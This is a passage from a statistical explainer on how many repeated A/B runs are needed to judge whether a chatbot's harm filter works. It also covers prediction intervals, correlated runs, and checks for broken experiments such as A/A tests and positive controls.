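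Wrong conclusions also have different consequences for websites and AI systems. Berman and colleagues estimate that a website misses a further improvement of 1.95% after a false success, assuming its owner stops looking for something better. A developer who wrongly withdraws a filter that cuts harm by 30% allows another 300 harmful replies per million conversations.

### Why verdicts can disagree more than results

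Buzbas and Devezer (2026) argue in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* that counts like "two of eight", used so far to summarize the larger project, are much less informative than they look.

Part of the problem is that a cut-off can turn a small difference between experiments into opposite verdicts. In one of their examples, each experiment has its own true effect, θ, and counts as a success if its estimate is above zero. The chance of success is

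Φ(θ/SE)

where SE is the standard error and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The chatbot's developer can replace zero with the 30% threshold. Suppose the filter truly cuts harm by 35% in March and 25% in April, and it passes if the estimated cut is above 30%. With a standard error of 10 percentage points, it has a 69% chance of passing in March and a 31% chance in April. With a standard error of 2.5 points, which takes about 16 times as much data, the chances are 98% and 2%.

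The larger tests give more accurate estimates and almost guarantee that the verdicts disagree. Someone who sees only "worked in March, failed in April" might look for a dramatic change, even though the filter prevented substantial harm in both months.

Buzbas and Devezer are more concerned about differences between experiments that don't show up in the verdicts. Replications usually differ in their participants, equipment or procedures, and these differences can change their chance of success. When replications all share the same unusual conditions, Buzbas and Devezer use the correction that Kaur applies to similar prompts, with ρ now measuring how much the success rate varies between sets of conditions. With ρ at 0.10, 100 such replications give about as much information as 9 exact ones, and no number of them gives more than 10 would. Buzbas and Devezer compare this to taking repeated readings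 from one thermometer, which cannot show whether the thermometer runs hot. Ten runs of the filter in the same week have a similar weakness, because they all share whatever was unusual about that week.

This can make even very different success rates hard to tell apart. In 50 exact replications, a result that replicates 80% of the time will usually have an observed rate between 70% and 90%, and one that replicates 20% of the time will usually have a rate between 10% and 30%. If ρ is 0.15, these ranges widen to 46% to 100% and 0% to 54%, so they overlap.

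Buzbas and Devezer chose the values of ρ for illustration, and they say that real replication projects do not follow this model. Each laboratory usually makes its own choices, so the conditions vary between replications and the average keeps improving as more results come in. But if each experiment contributes only one yes-or-no verdict, we can't tell from the verdicts how much the conditions matter. For example, a filter that has a 50% chance of passing every month could produce the same record as one that always passes in half of the months and always fails in the others.

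The argument is a good reason to distrust counts of successes and failures, including "two of eight". Even if the eight website experiments had been exact repeats, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 65%. The argument is a much weaker objection to the finding about rounded buttons, which compares a claimed 55% with three estimates below 1%. The developer can avoid most of the problem by recording each run's estimate and interval, not just whether it passed.

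### Two attempts to reduce toxic comments

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built chatbots to talk with people who had posted toxic comments in seven communities on Reddit, a discussion site, hoping to improve their later behaviour. This is closer to a safety mitigation than changing a button's shape is. They invited only people who had recently had a comment removed that an automatic classifier also rated as toxic. They randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to a chatbot or to a comparison group without one, and compared their comments in the four weeks before and after the removal.

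In the first wave, from August to December 2023, the chatbots asked people about the comment they had posted. Many found this condescending. For the second wave, which ran until April 2024, Foote and colleagues rewrote the instructions, the opening message and the invitation to encourage more casual conversation about online behaviour in general.

| Outcome | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
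| Participants | 396 | 497 |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Effect on average toxicity, in standard deviations | −0.09 (−0.32 to 0.15) | 0.05 (−0.13 to 0.22) |
| Effect on the chance of having another comment removed, in percentage points | −2.4 (−13.2 to 8.4) | 0.2 (−8.0 to 8.5) |

The conversations improved a lot, but behaviour did not change significantly in either wave. These results may be inconclusive or may rule out a worthwhile improvement, depending on how large that improvement would need to be. Without a chatbot, roughly 70% of people in the first wave and 58% in the second would have had another comment removed. Both intervals rule out a 30% cut, which would have lowered those figures by about 21 and 17 points. Neither rules out a 10% cut, which might be worthwhile for a cheap automatic message.

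A rough pooled estimate for average toxicity is almost exactly zero, with an interval of about 0.14 standard deviations either way. That makes a large benefit from this general approach less likely. But the second wave was not a replication of the first, because both the chatbots and the people who agreed to talk to them had changed. About 20% accepted the first invitation and 9% the second. Two negative results from different versions support a broader claim than two from the same version, but they are weaker evidence that either version would fail again.

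Foote and colleagues suggest that the people who had good conversations may have rarely posted toxic comments to begin with, which would leave little improvement to detect. Their finding that people with a more toxic history were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot supports this explanation. The chatbots used GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4, so the trial is weak evidence about what newer models could achieve.

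### The same guidance with opposite effects

An identical intervention may not produce the same result if the underlying model changes. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents simulated hacking tasks that required them to find a piece of information on a small network, complete a series of steps and then use the information. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, often failed, apparently because it couldn't retain the information long enough.

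Shao and colleagues first tried reminding the agent of the information late in the task. They ran five pairs of attempts. In each pair, one attempt was assigned the reminder and the other a placebo message with no useful guidance. Both attempts got far enough to receive their message in only two pairs, and all four of those attempts succeeded. The reminder showed no benefit, but the experiment hardly tested it. Most of the failed attempts never found the information, often because the agent kept trying to log in to one service instead of looking at the web pages on the others.

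They then designed a message that explained which services were web pages and which one required a login. After a small pilot, they tested it on 92 new versions of the task, again comparing it with a placebo message of the same length. Later they repeated the experiment on Gemini 3.7 Flash with the same tasks, messages and analysis rules, all fixed before they saw the newer model's results. A few attempts crashed, so the table covers slightly fewer than 92 pairs.

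| Outcome | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the information with guidance | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 72 of 91 (79.1%) |
| Found the information with the placebo | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
| Completed the task with guidance | 94.3% | 30.8% |
| Completed the task with the placebo | 64.4% | 44.0% |

The guidance helped the older model find the information but made the newer one worse at it. Both results would be very unlikely by chance alone (p < 0.0001 for each). The evidence for a difference in how often the newer model completed the whole task was weaker (p = 0.08). The newer model nearly always found the information without guidance, which left almost no room for improvement, but Shao and colleagues do not establish why the guidance made it worse.

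Pooling the two models' results would hide the large effect that the guidance had on each. Across both models, agents found the information 87% of the time with guidance and 83% with the placebo, a difference that is not significant. An analyst who had only those totals might conclude that the guidance did very little.

The experiment measured how well agents performed a task, not how safe they were, and compared only two models in one artificial setting, so it cannot show how often a safety mitigation's effect would reverse in the same way. It still gives the chatbot's developer a practical reason to record which model was used in each run.

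## How many repeated tests are enough?

The guidance that Shao and colleagues tested helped one model and hindered another, so a verdict based on either model alone would have been wrong for the other. A filter's effect can also vary from one date to the next, so a developer who wants to know whether the filter works in general needs to test it on several dates. The number of dates needed depends mostly on how much the filter's true effect varies between them.

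### Two sources of variation

A simple model splits the result of each run into parts:

observed effect = average effect + date-specific deviation + sampling error

The date-specific deviation is how much better or worse than usual the filter really worked on that date, perhaps because more evaders were active. Its variance is τ² (tau squared), the between-date variance. The sampling error, with variance s², arises because a run covers only some of the possible conversations. Statisticians call this a random-effects model and use it in meta-analysis to combine the results of separate studies.

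The arithmetic is easier with the natural logarithm of the ratio of the harm rate with the filter to the rate without it. On this scale, no change is 0 and a 30% cut is ln 0.7 = −0.357, so the smallest worthwhile effect, δ, is 0.357. *The Impact of Study Size on Meta-analyses* uses the same cut and scale to judge the power of medical meta-analyses. If the filter does nothing, a run with 150,000 conversations per group produces about 150 harmful replies in each, and s² is about 1/150 + 1/150 = 0.0133.

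The average of k independent runs has a variance of

(τ² + s²)/k

A larger sample in each run reduces s², but only testing on more dates reduces the contribution of τ². The table shows 450,000 conversations per group split across different numbers of dates.

| Runs | Conversations per group in each run | Standard error if τ = 0 | Standard error if τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 0.067 | 0.211 |
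| 3 | 150,000 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| 9 | 50,000 | 0.067 | 0.094 |

If the effect never changes between runs, dividing the conversations among several runs makes no difference to the standard error. If the effect varies between runs with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.2, nine small runs give less than half the standard error of one big run. The big run's standard error could never fall below 0.2, however many conversations it included.

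If an analyst ignores τ, enlarging the run can make a false verdict of failure more likely. Suppose the filter cuts harm by 30% on average, with τ = 0.2, and the analyst declares failure whenever a single run shows a cut smaller than 30% by more than sampling error would explain. The analyst expects to be wrong 5% of the time, but is wrong 19% of the time with 150,000 conversations per group and 37% with 1.5 million. As the sample grows further, the error rate approaches 50%, because the run measures the effect on its own date almost perfectly, and that effect is below average on half of all dates.

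### The number of runs

Suppose the filter's true average effect is nil, and the developer wants an 80% chance of excluding a worthwhile cut with a one-sided test at the 5% level. To exclude it, the estimated average has to be at least 1.645 standard errors away from a 30% cut. For 80% of estimates to be that far away, the true average has to be a further 0.84 standard errors away, making about 2.49 in total. The standard error is the square root of (τ² + s²)/k, so solving for k gives

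k ≈ 6.2(τ² + s²)/δ²

The table applies this formula to runs with 150,000 conversations per group and rounds up. The last column gives the number of runs needed when the developer has to estimate the variation from those runs.

| τ | True effects on 95% of dates | Runs needed if τ is known | Runs needed if τ is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change on any date | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 18% cut to 22% rise | 2 | 3 |
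| 0.2 | 32% cut to 48% rise | 3 | 5 |
| 0.35 | 50% cut to 99% rise | 7 | 9 |

The last column is higher because a few results can agree by luck and make the filter look steadier than it is. With three runs, an analyst who treats the observed spread as exact will wrongly exclude a worthwhile cut about 12% of the time instead of 5%. The usual correction allows for this uncertainty by replacing 1.645 with a larger number from the t distribution. For runs of equal size, this is the same as the Hartung-Knapp method, which *Random effects meta‐analysis* found to be accurate in most settings, including those with few studies and large differences between them. The paper also reports that the method does less well when the studies have very unequal sizes.

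If the developer knows nothing about τ, five runs on well-separated dates are a reasonable starting point. Five runs are enough if the variation is moderate, and the results will give some indication of whether it is larger. Making each run larger is a poor substitute for adding runs. With τ at 0.35, even unlimited conversations per run would reduce the number of runs required only from seven to six.

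The formula also assumes that the filter does nothing on average. If the filter cuts harm by 15%, excluding a 30% cut takes about nine runs with τ at 0.2, even if the developer knows τ. A filter that falls just short of the threshold could take dozens of runs to rule out. The developer may then do better to decide based on the estimated benefit and the filter's cost than to keep testing until the interval excludes 30%.

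Medical research gives some support for the figure of five. Jackson and Turner (2017), in *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, calculated the power of 1,991 Cochrane meta-analyses and found that a random-effects meta-analysis generally needed at least five studies to have more power than the individual studies in it. Combining fewer studies may not increase power, because the analyst has to allow for variation in the effect between studies and for not knowing how large that variation is. If the studies all measured the same effect, combining them would always increase power.

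If the filter does nothing on a particular date, a run with 150,000 conversations per group has a better than 80% chance of excluding a 30% cut on that date. If τ is 0.2 and the developer has to estimate it, two runs have only a 27% chance of excluding an average cut of 30% across dates. The chance rises to 54% with three runs, 76% with four and 88% with five. A single run is more likely to give a clear result than two, three or four because measuring the filter's effect on one date is easier than estimating its average effect across dates.

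Jackson and Turner calculated power from the effects observed in the medical studies, so their results share some of the weaknesses of observed power. They recommend against routinely calculating power this way, and do so only to compare meta-analyses with individual studies in general. Their figure of five is also based on medical trials, whose results may vary more or less than those from runs of a chatbot filter.

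### Many small runs or a few large ones?

The cheapest plan depends on the cost of starting each run. *The Design of Replication Studies* develops methods for choosing the number and size of studies together. It applies them to the Many Labs Project, in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The project may have had enough statistical power to detect some of the larger differences between laboratories, but other designs would have cost less or given more precise results.

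For the filter, let C be the cost of setting up a run, measured as the number of conversations per group that the developer could collect for the same money. The most efficient run size is

n = √(2,000C/τ²)

The 2,000 comes from the harm rate, because s² is about 2,000/n when 1 reply in 1,000 is harmful. If setting up a run costs as much as 50,000 conversations per group and τ is 0.2, the best run size is also 50,000 conversations per group. Four runs of that size would meet the 80% target if τ were known, and would use 200,000 conversations per group in total. Three runs of 150,000 would use 450,000.

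The best size rises as τ falls, because there is less to gain from testing on different dates. It also rises if each date requires a lot of fixed work, such as hiring a red team. In live tests, the calculation should also count the harm from each conversation to people in the holdback group, who go without a filter that may work.

### Why one repeat rarely settles a disagreement

If a run in March shows a benefit and one in April doesn't, comparing the two is usually a weak test of whether the effect changed. Each result has its own sampling error, and the difference between them contains both, as Hedges and Schauer (2019) show in *More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication*.

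If two studies of the same size each have 80% power to detect the original effect, and that effect disappears between them, a test comparing their results has only a 51% chance of detecting the change. The chance rises to 63% if each study has 90% power. For it to reach 80%, each study would need about 98% power.

If the filter cuts harm by 30% in March and does nothing in April, runs with 150,000 conversations per group have about a 55% chance of showing a significant difference between the months. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 270,000 conversations per group in each month. If the March run is already finished, enlarging only the April run is impractical, because the error in the March result remains and even an April run of unlimited size would only just reach 80%.

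Showing that two runs agree is even harder. A non-significant difference does not prove agreement, just as a non-significant effect does not prove that a filter is useless. Hedges and Schauer consider a test whose null hypothesis is that the effects differ. The test detects agreement at most 32% of the time when two equal studies with 80% power have the same true effect, even if the analyst accepts any effect in the same direction as agreement.

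Comparing the first result with the average of additional runs does not solve the problem either, because the comparison still includes the first run's error. Hedges and Schauer recommend giving the first study no special status and examining how much all the results vary. The developer would therefore treat the disappointing March run as one result among several, rather than asking whether each later run confirms it.

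Estimating that variation takes many runs. With two, the standard error of the estimate of τ² is always larger than τ². Runs can also agree so closely that the usual estimate of τ is zero. If τ is 0.2 and each run has 150,000 conversations per group, this happens 38% of the time with two runs and 9% of the time with five.

A standard test for variation adds up the squared distances of the results from their average and divides by s². With these runs, it needs eight dates for an 80% chance of detecting a τ of 0.2, and about 39 for a τ of 0.1. So if the test detects no variation in five runs, a developer still shouldn't assume that τ is zero. It's safer to use the estimate that allows for τ.

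Hedges and Schauer list conventions from different sciences for when variation is small enough to ignore. In particle physics τ² can be up to a quarter of the sampling variance, in personnel psychology a third, and in medicine two-thirds. These conventions are a poor guide for the filter because the ratio of τ² to sampling variance depends on the size of the run. With 150,000 conversations per group, a τ of 0.2 gives a τ² three times the sampling variance, which is above every limit. With 15,000, the same τ² is 0.3 times the sampling variance, which is negligible by the standards of personnel psychology and medicine, although the filter is just as inconsistent. The developer should compare τ with the smallest worthwhile effect instead.

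A second run is still useful because it improves the estimate of the average effect, even if it can't show whether the effect changed.

### Does it work on average, ever, or next month?

The formula for k concerns the filter's average effect over a period, which is the right measure if the developer will either leave the filter on all year or remove it. But a filter with no average effect can still be useful on some dates. If the average effect is zero and τ is 0.35, the filter cuts harm by at least 30% on about 15% of dates and raises harm on others.

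Hedges and Schauer (2019) distinguish the consistency of effects from the share of effects above some threshold in *Consistency of Effects Is Important in Replication*, a reply to critics. They imagine five studies with true effects of 0.1, 0.2, 5, 10 and 20. All five effects exceed a threshold of zero, but few scientists would say that the first and last studies had found the same thing. Similarly, a developer could find that a filter always reduces harm, but by amounts ranging from trivial to very large.

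If the developer only wants to know whether the filter ever works, one convincing result is enough. For example, the filter might stop a type of attack that appears only occasionally, and the developer could keep it ready for those times. But the more tests someone runs, the more likely a useless filter is to look good by chance. If each run has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit from a useless filter, twelve runs have a 26% chance of showing at least one. The developer should therefore confirm a lone success with another run while the same conditions last, or require stronger evidence from each run.

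Showing that the filter never works is impossible, and showing that it rarely works takes many runs. Suppose it works on half of all dates and each run has an 80% chance of detecting the effect when it is present. A run on a random date then has a 60% chance of finding no effect, and the chance that six such runs all find none is below 5%. If the filter works on only a tenth of dates, getting below 5% takes 36 runs. Testing during known attacks would be much quicker than waiting for a random date to coincide with one.

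A developer deciding whether to leave the filter on next month needs a prediction interval, a range for the true effect on a new date. A confidence interval for the average describes only how well the developer knows the average. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, describe the usual formula:

estimated average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

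Here τ² is the estimated between-date variance and SE is the standard error of the average. The multiplier t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, so it is very large when there are few runs. The table shows 95% intervals for runs with 150,000 conversations per group, where the estimated average is no change and the estimated τ is 0.2.

| Runs | Interval for the average effect | Interval for the effect on a new date |
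|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% cut to 77% rise | 95% cut to a 21-fold increase |
| 5 | 25% cut to 33% rise | 51% cut to 105% rise |
| 12 | 14% cut to 16% rise | 37% cut to 60% rise |
| Unlimited | No change | 32% cut to 48% rise |

After twelve runs, the developer can be confident that the filter doesn't cut harm by 30% on average, but it could still cut harm by 30% next month. More runs will eventually give a precise estimate of the average, but the interval for a new date will stay at least as wide as the true variation in the effect between dates. To narrow it further, the developer has to learn what makes the filter work better on some dates, such as the share of evaders, and predict the effect under next month's conditions.

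The prediction interval covers the true effect on a new date, but the result of a new run will vary more because it also contains sampling error. After the twelve runs in the table, the 95% range for a thirteenth result would run from about a 41% cut to a 71% rise. A result inside that range is no reason to think the filter has changed.

Mátrai and colleagues also explain that the 95% in a 95% prediction interval, which is commonly misunderstood, is an average. If many analysts each collected a set of studies and calculated an interval, the intervals would contain 95% of true effects on average, but any one interval may contain many more or many fewer. In their simulations with few studies, most intervals covered nearly all true effects, while some covered far too few. The usual formula can also miss the 95% average when there are few studies. A newer method, which simulates many possible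 values, keeps the right average even with three studies, but individual intervals still vary. A developer with five runs should therefore treat the prediction interval as a rough indication of how much the effect may vary.

### When twelve runs count as three or four

All these calculations assume that the date-specific deviations are independent. Runs in neighbouring weeks often share the same users, attackers and news, so an unusual week is likely to follow another unusual week. Suppose results one week apart have a correlation of 0.6, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further week, to 0.36 after two weeks and 0.22 after three. A common approximation for the number of independent runs that would provide the same information is

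k(1 − r)/(1 + r)

where r is the correlation between neighbours. For twelve weekly runs, this gives 12 × 0.4/1.6 = 3. The approximation is slightly pessimistic for a short series, and the exact answer is about 3.6. An analyst who treats the twelve as independent will report an interval only a little more than half as wide as it should be.

Spacing the runs out helps a lot. At the same rate of decline, results four weeks apart have a correlation of only 0.13. Three runs at that spacing provide as much information as 2.5 independent ones, so the developer gets about 70% of the information from a quarter of the runs. Twelve runs at the same spacing, which take most of a year, provide as much as about nine independent ones.

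Some dependence does not fade with time. For example, if every run uses the same faulty harm detector, testing in a different month won't help. With one run per date, the developer can't work out τ from the pass-or-fail verdicts that Buzbas and Devezer criticise, but can work it out from each run's estimate. The number of harmful replies in a run shows how much sampling error to expect in its estimate, so the developer can attribute any additional variation between dates to τ.

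### What a longer run can do

A developer might try to replace several runs with one long experiment. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, examined how much extra days helped in 500 experiments at YouTube by comparing the width of each confidence interval after one day with its width later.

If each day brought an entirely new set of users, 14 days of data would make the interval 73% narrower than one day. The interval was only 24% narrower on average for the number of people using YouTube each day, and 58% narrower for crashes. The reductions were smaller because the experiments kept the same people in the same groups. Someone who uses YouTube every day this week will probably do so next week, so another week of data on that person adds little. Crashes are less predictable from one day to the next, so extra days narrowed that interval more.

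Li and Yu model the width after T days, relative to the width after one day, as

√(1/T + ρ(T − 1)/T)

where ρ is the correlation between the same user's results on different days. As T grows, the relative width approaches √ρ and stops shrinking. The figures for daily use imply a ρ of about 0.55, so even an endless experiment would narrow that interval by only about 26%. Doubling the number of users would narrow it by 29%. For crashes, the implied ρ is about 0.11 and the limit is about 66%. Li and Yu estimated ρ from 100 experiments, and the formula closely matched the average widths in the other 400.

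Harmful chatbot replies could resemble either measure. If they are mostly rare accidents, a user's count on one day does little to predict their count on the next, and extra days would help almost as much as they do for crashes. If most come from a few users determined to evade the safeguards, those users will keep producing them day after day, and the developer will need more users rather than more days. Larsen and colleagues likewise advise against simply extending an experiment that has too little power.

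Reassigning people to groups each day would make the days nearly independent if the experiment included only a small share of users. But a feature that appears and disappears might confuse people, and the developer couldn't measure effects that build up over time. The developer could instead adjust for each person's behaviour before the experiment. In one of Li and Yu's examples, with a ρ of 0.6 and seven days of earlier data, this adjustment is more precise than daily reassignment for experiments of up to 11 days.

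Li and Yu assume that the effect stays the same during the experiment, so their formula describes how sampling error shrinks with time and leaves out τ. A two-week run might measure the filter's effect very precisely, but only for those two neighbouring weeks. If the developer has six weeks for testing in a year, three separate two-week runs will usually give a better estimate of the average effect than six weeks in a row.

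### Results from an older version

The developer may already have several runs from before the chatbot moved to a new model. Giving them full weight assumes that the filter has the same average effect on both models. Suppose five runs on the old model average no change, and the first run on the new model shows a 30% cut. If τ is 0.2 and each run has 150,000 conversations per group, the pooled estimate is a 6% cut, and the one-sided test rules out a cut larger than about 19%. The developer would conclude that the filter had failed, even though the only run on the current model suggests that it is worth keeping.

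Discarding old runs completely may waste information, especially after a small update. The statistical model can include a variance term, ω², for how much the average effect changes between versions. The table shows how many runs on the new version would provide as much information as five on the old one.

| Typical change in effect between versions (ω) | Value of five old runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 new runs |
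| 0.1 | 2.6 new runs |
| 0.3 | 0.5 new runs |

If ω is 0.3, even an unlimited number of old runs would be worth only about 0.6 of a new one, because they would precisely measure only how the filter worked on a system that no longer exists.

Nobody can estimate ω reliably from a single version change, so the developer has to judge how much the change is likely to affect the filter. Rewording a greeting in the system prompt probably doesn't affect the comparison, but a new underlying model easily could, as it did in Shao and colleagues' experiment. After a change like that, the safest approach is to restart the count and use the old results only for planning. The same applies after a major change to the filter itself, because the old runs tested a different mitigation.

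### Borrowing from earlier experiments

Planning the number of runs requires a value for τ before there is enough data to estimate it. One solution is to borrow a value from similar experiments. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* compared original laboratory experiments with single repeats, and borrowed a standard deviation of 0.21 for the variation between true effects from a review of studies repeated at several sites. Allowing for this variation made little difference to its conclusions, probably because the sampling errors were much larger.

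That 0.21 applies to differences measured in standard deviations, so a developer can't use it for the logarithm of a harm rate. Borrowed values can also vary widely. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* reports τ² values from 0 to 0.54, with an average of 0.11, in one collection of psychology meta-analyses. If the filter's τ² could be anywhere in that range on its own scale, the formula would require anywhere from 1 to 27 runs.

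The same article describes five attempts by Lewis and Frank to repeat an experiment on how people learn categories. The first attempt found an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 1.49 in the original. They then removed small differences between their procedure and the original, and the final attempt found 0.71. The estimated τ² across the five attempts was 0.04. Some variation between runs can therefore come from the procedure. A developer can avoid mixing that variation with changes in the filter's effect by keeping the prompts, grading rules and definition of harm the same.

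Companies that run many experiments can also borrow an average effect. Li (2025), in *Learning Across Experiments and Time*, explains a method called empirical Bayes, which moves each experiment's estimate towards the average of a larger collection:

adjusted estimate = (1 − B) × collection average + B × new estimate

B equals τ²/(τ² + v), where v is the new estimate's sampling variance and τ² is the variance of true effects between experiments in the collection. When the new estimate is noisy, B is small and the collection has more influence. Those experiments may have tested entirely different changes, so τ² can't simply replace the between-date variance of one filter.

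This works only if the new experiment resembles the others. Suppose a small run of the filter, with 15,000 conversations per group, finds a 30% cut. The developer adjusts that estimate using results from ordinary product changes, which have an average effect of zero and a τ of 0.2 on the same scale. B is about 0.23, so the adjusted estimate is a cut of only about 8%. If most of those changes were new button designs, their results are a weak reason to doubt a safety filter.

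Li's alternative borrows only from similar experiments. It first selects experiments with similar numbers of users and similar arrival patterns over time, then narrows these to those with similar estimated outcomes. To avoid using the same random error twice, it bases the selection on predictions that exclude the experiment under study. In data from 78 experiments at the retailer ASOS, the method reduced the average squared error by 27.2%, compared with 1.2% when every experiment borrowed from the whole collection. It improved the estimates in 82.4% of the experiments.

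These results suggest that choosing comparable experiments matters much more than collecting as many as possible. But mitigations tested on similar traffic may work for different reasons, and few developers will have dozens of comparable safety experiments. Li also warns that mixing early and late results can introduce errors when effects change over time, even within one experiment. A developer with only a few relevant experiments can use them to choose a cautious value of τ when planning, then rely on the filter's own runs to estimate its effect.

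## How can a failed mitigation be told from a broken test or a passing change?

More runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance and from differences between dates, but they don't help if nobody switched the filter on or if the software that counts harmful replies is broken. Checking for such faults usually takes much less effort than another run, so the developer should do it before treating a negative result as evidence about the filter.

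### Did the filter reach its users?

A developer may turn the filter on for the chatbot's website but forget the phone app, or change a setting that half the servers never read. If the filter records a score for every reply it examines, nearly all replies in the filtered group and none in the holdback group should have one. Staff can also use test accounts in each group to send a few requests that the filter should block.

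Partial coverage is easier to miss than a filter that is completely off. Suppose the filter cuts harm by 30% wherever it runs but covers only 60% of the conversations in its group, because the other 40% come through the app, which doesn't have it. Harm in that group falls from 1,000 to 820 per million conversations, an 18% cut, and a large enough run would rule out a worthwhile effect.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for trials that give some people access to an AI system and measure how their performance or wellbeing changes. Such trials don't test safeguards, but some of the advice also applies to tests that do. Researchers should track what participants actually used and base the main result on everyone in each group, including people who did not get what the trial assigned them. For the filter, that result is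 the 18% cut. Dividing it by the 60% coverage gives an estimated 30% cut where the filter ran, if app and website users would have had the same rate of harm without it. Comparing website users in the two groups gives the same estimate without that assumption.

Under the guidelines, researchers should also write down beforehand how a treatment might fail and how they would detect each failure, because a null result is otherwise hard to interpret. The developer's list might include a filter that scores dangerous replies too low and users who reword a blocked request until it succeeds. The guidelines are a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

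### Two groups that should be the same

An A/A test runs the whole experiment with the same version of the chatbot in both groups, so any difference must come from chance or a fault in the experiment. At the 5% significance level, about one A/A test in 20 should find a significant difference. Five or more out of 20 would do so by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so if that happens, the developer should suspect the assignment, the records or the analysis. A common error is treating conversations as independent when some users have dozens each.

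Analysts can imitate an A/A test by randomly splitting the holdback group's data a thousand times. This takes almost no effort, but it checks only the analysis, because it does not use the system that assigns live users to groups.

### Group sizes that reveal a fault

The LinkedIn check described earlier looks for what experimenters call a sample ratio mismatch. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists incorrect assignment, lost records and data processing among the causes. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) explains that running more experiments at once makes a company's assignment system more complex and bugs more likely.

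For an experiment that should split users evenly, the test statistic is

z = (n₁ − n₂)/√(n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. A value beyond 3 in either direction would occur by chance about once in 370 experiments. Kohavi and colleagues found a value of 46 in a second study from the paper that claimed a 55% rise from rounded buttons. That study showed curved adverts 65,495 times and sharp-angled ones 83,331 times. It relied on Google Ads, which aims adverts at people likely to click on them, so the comparison was not random in the first place.

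To find the source of a mismatch, Chen and colleagues calculate the ratio separately for first-time and returning users. An imbalance among first-time users suggests a fault in the implementation. If only returning users are unbalanced, the filter may be changing who comes back.

The test of Wikimedia's donation box, which showed an implausible 15% fall, had a mismatch that varied over time. Kohavi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a bug in either assignment or data recording. The same fault could hide a filter's effect if harm also varied over time. For example, attackers might double the rate of harm in the second of two weeks that each have a million conversations.

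| Week | Conversations with the filter | Harm per million, filter off | Harm per million, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 50% | 1,000 | 700 |
| Attack | 90% | 2,000 | 1,400 |

The filter cuts the rate of harmful replies by 30% in each week. But over the fortnight, the filtered group has 1,150 harmful replies per million conversations and the holdback has 1,167, a cut of about 1%. The overall cut looks small because most of the filtered group's conversations took place during the attack. Comparing the groups within each week shows the 30% cut.

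Equal group sizes don't prove the data are sound when harm is rare. A run with 150,000 conversations per group has about 150 harmful replies in the holdback. If 45 of them were missing from the logs, the holdback would look as safe as a group with a filter that cuts harm by 30%. The missing conversations would change the difference in group size by only 45, while chance alone typically produces a difference of about 550.

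### A change that has to work

An A/A test can't detect a harm counter that never counts anything, because both groups would show no harm and the test would pass. To find this kind of fault, the developer needs a positive control, which is a change already known to work that goes through the same assignment, logging, grading and analysis as the filter.

To check that the test works, the developer can replace a random half of the replies to a fixed set of prompts with a plain refusal. This must halve the number of harmful replies, so if the measured rate barely moves, the test is broken. Live users would not tolerate a chatbot that refused half of their requests, but a small third group could receive a very strict version of the filter. If earlier work has shown that the strict version cuts harm by 80%, detecting its effect takes only about 15,000 conversations per group, a tenth of the number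 needed to detect a 30% cut.

A positive control that works shows only that the test can detect an effect of that size, produced in that way. A test that easily detects an 80% cut may still be too small to detect a 30% one. A control that doesn't use the filter, such as a usage limit, also won't reveal a fault in how the servers load the filter, so the strict version of the filter is a better control.

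### Why repeating a broken test doesn't fix it

If two independent runs at 80% power are both non-significant, the chance that the filter works falls from 50% to 4%, as calculated earlier. Now suppose there was a 10% chance that the same fault, such as a broken harm detector, made both runs non-significant whether or not the filter works.

If the filter works, the probability of two negative runs is

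0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20² = 0.136

If it does nothing, the probability is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95² = 0.912

The two negative runs therefore multiply the odds that the filter works by 0.136/0.912, or 0.15. That leaves a 13% chance that it works, more than three times what it would be if the runs were independent.

| Non-significant runs | Chance the filter works, with no shared fault possible | With a 10% chance of a shared fault |
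|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 23% |
| 2 | 4% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 11% |

After three runs, further negative results hardly change the answer, because if the filter does work, a fault in the test is almost certainly why every run missed it. A positive control is much more useful than a fourth run, provided the fault would hide the control too. If the control shows up clearly in the data, the fault is ruled out, and two negative runs again leave a 4% chance that they missed a working filter. If a control with 90% power fails to show up, the chance of a fault rises from 10% to about 53%.

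A single fault can affect many experiments. Matias found possible problems in 22% of the tests in an archive of headline experiments that the news site Upworthy ran from 2013 to 2015. Upworthy Research Archive's *About the Archive* dates the problems to between June 2013 and January 2014. Matias and the rest of the archive's team think the most likely cause is the web cache, a service that stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. It probably stored a page with one headline and showed it to everyone until the copy expired, then did the same with another headline.

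According to *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive*, the website was probably randomising correctly. The cache belonged to another company, so an engineer who read Upworthy's code would have found nothing wrong. Repeating a headline test that autumn would have repeated the fault. The archive's team worked with the researchers behind six published studies and found that no earlier result was materially affected, but it discourages using data from those months for confirmatory work.

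Runs protect better against shared faults when they differ in the parts that might be broken. The developer can have people grade a sample of replies in one run, use another judge model in the next, and count harmful replies from a separate set of logs.

### Comparing dates without confusing them

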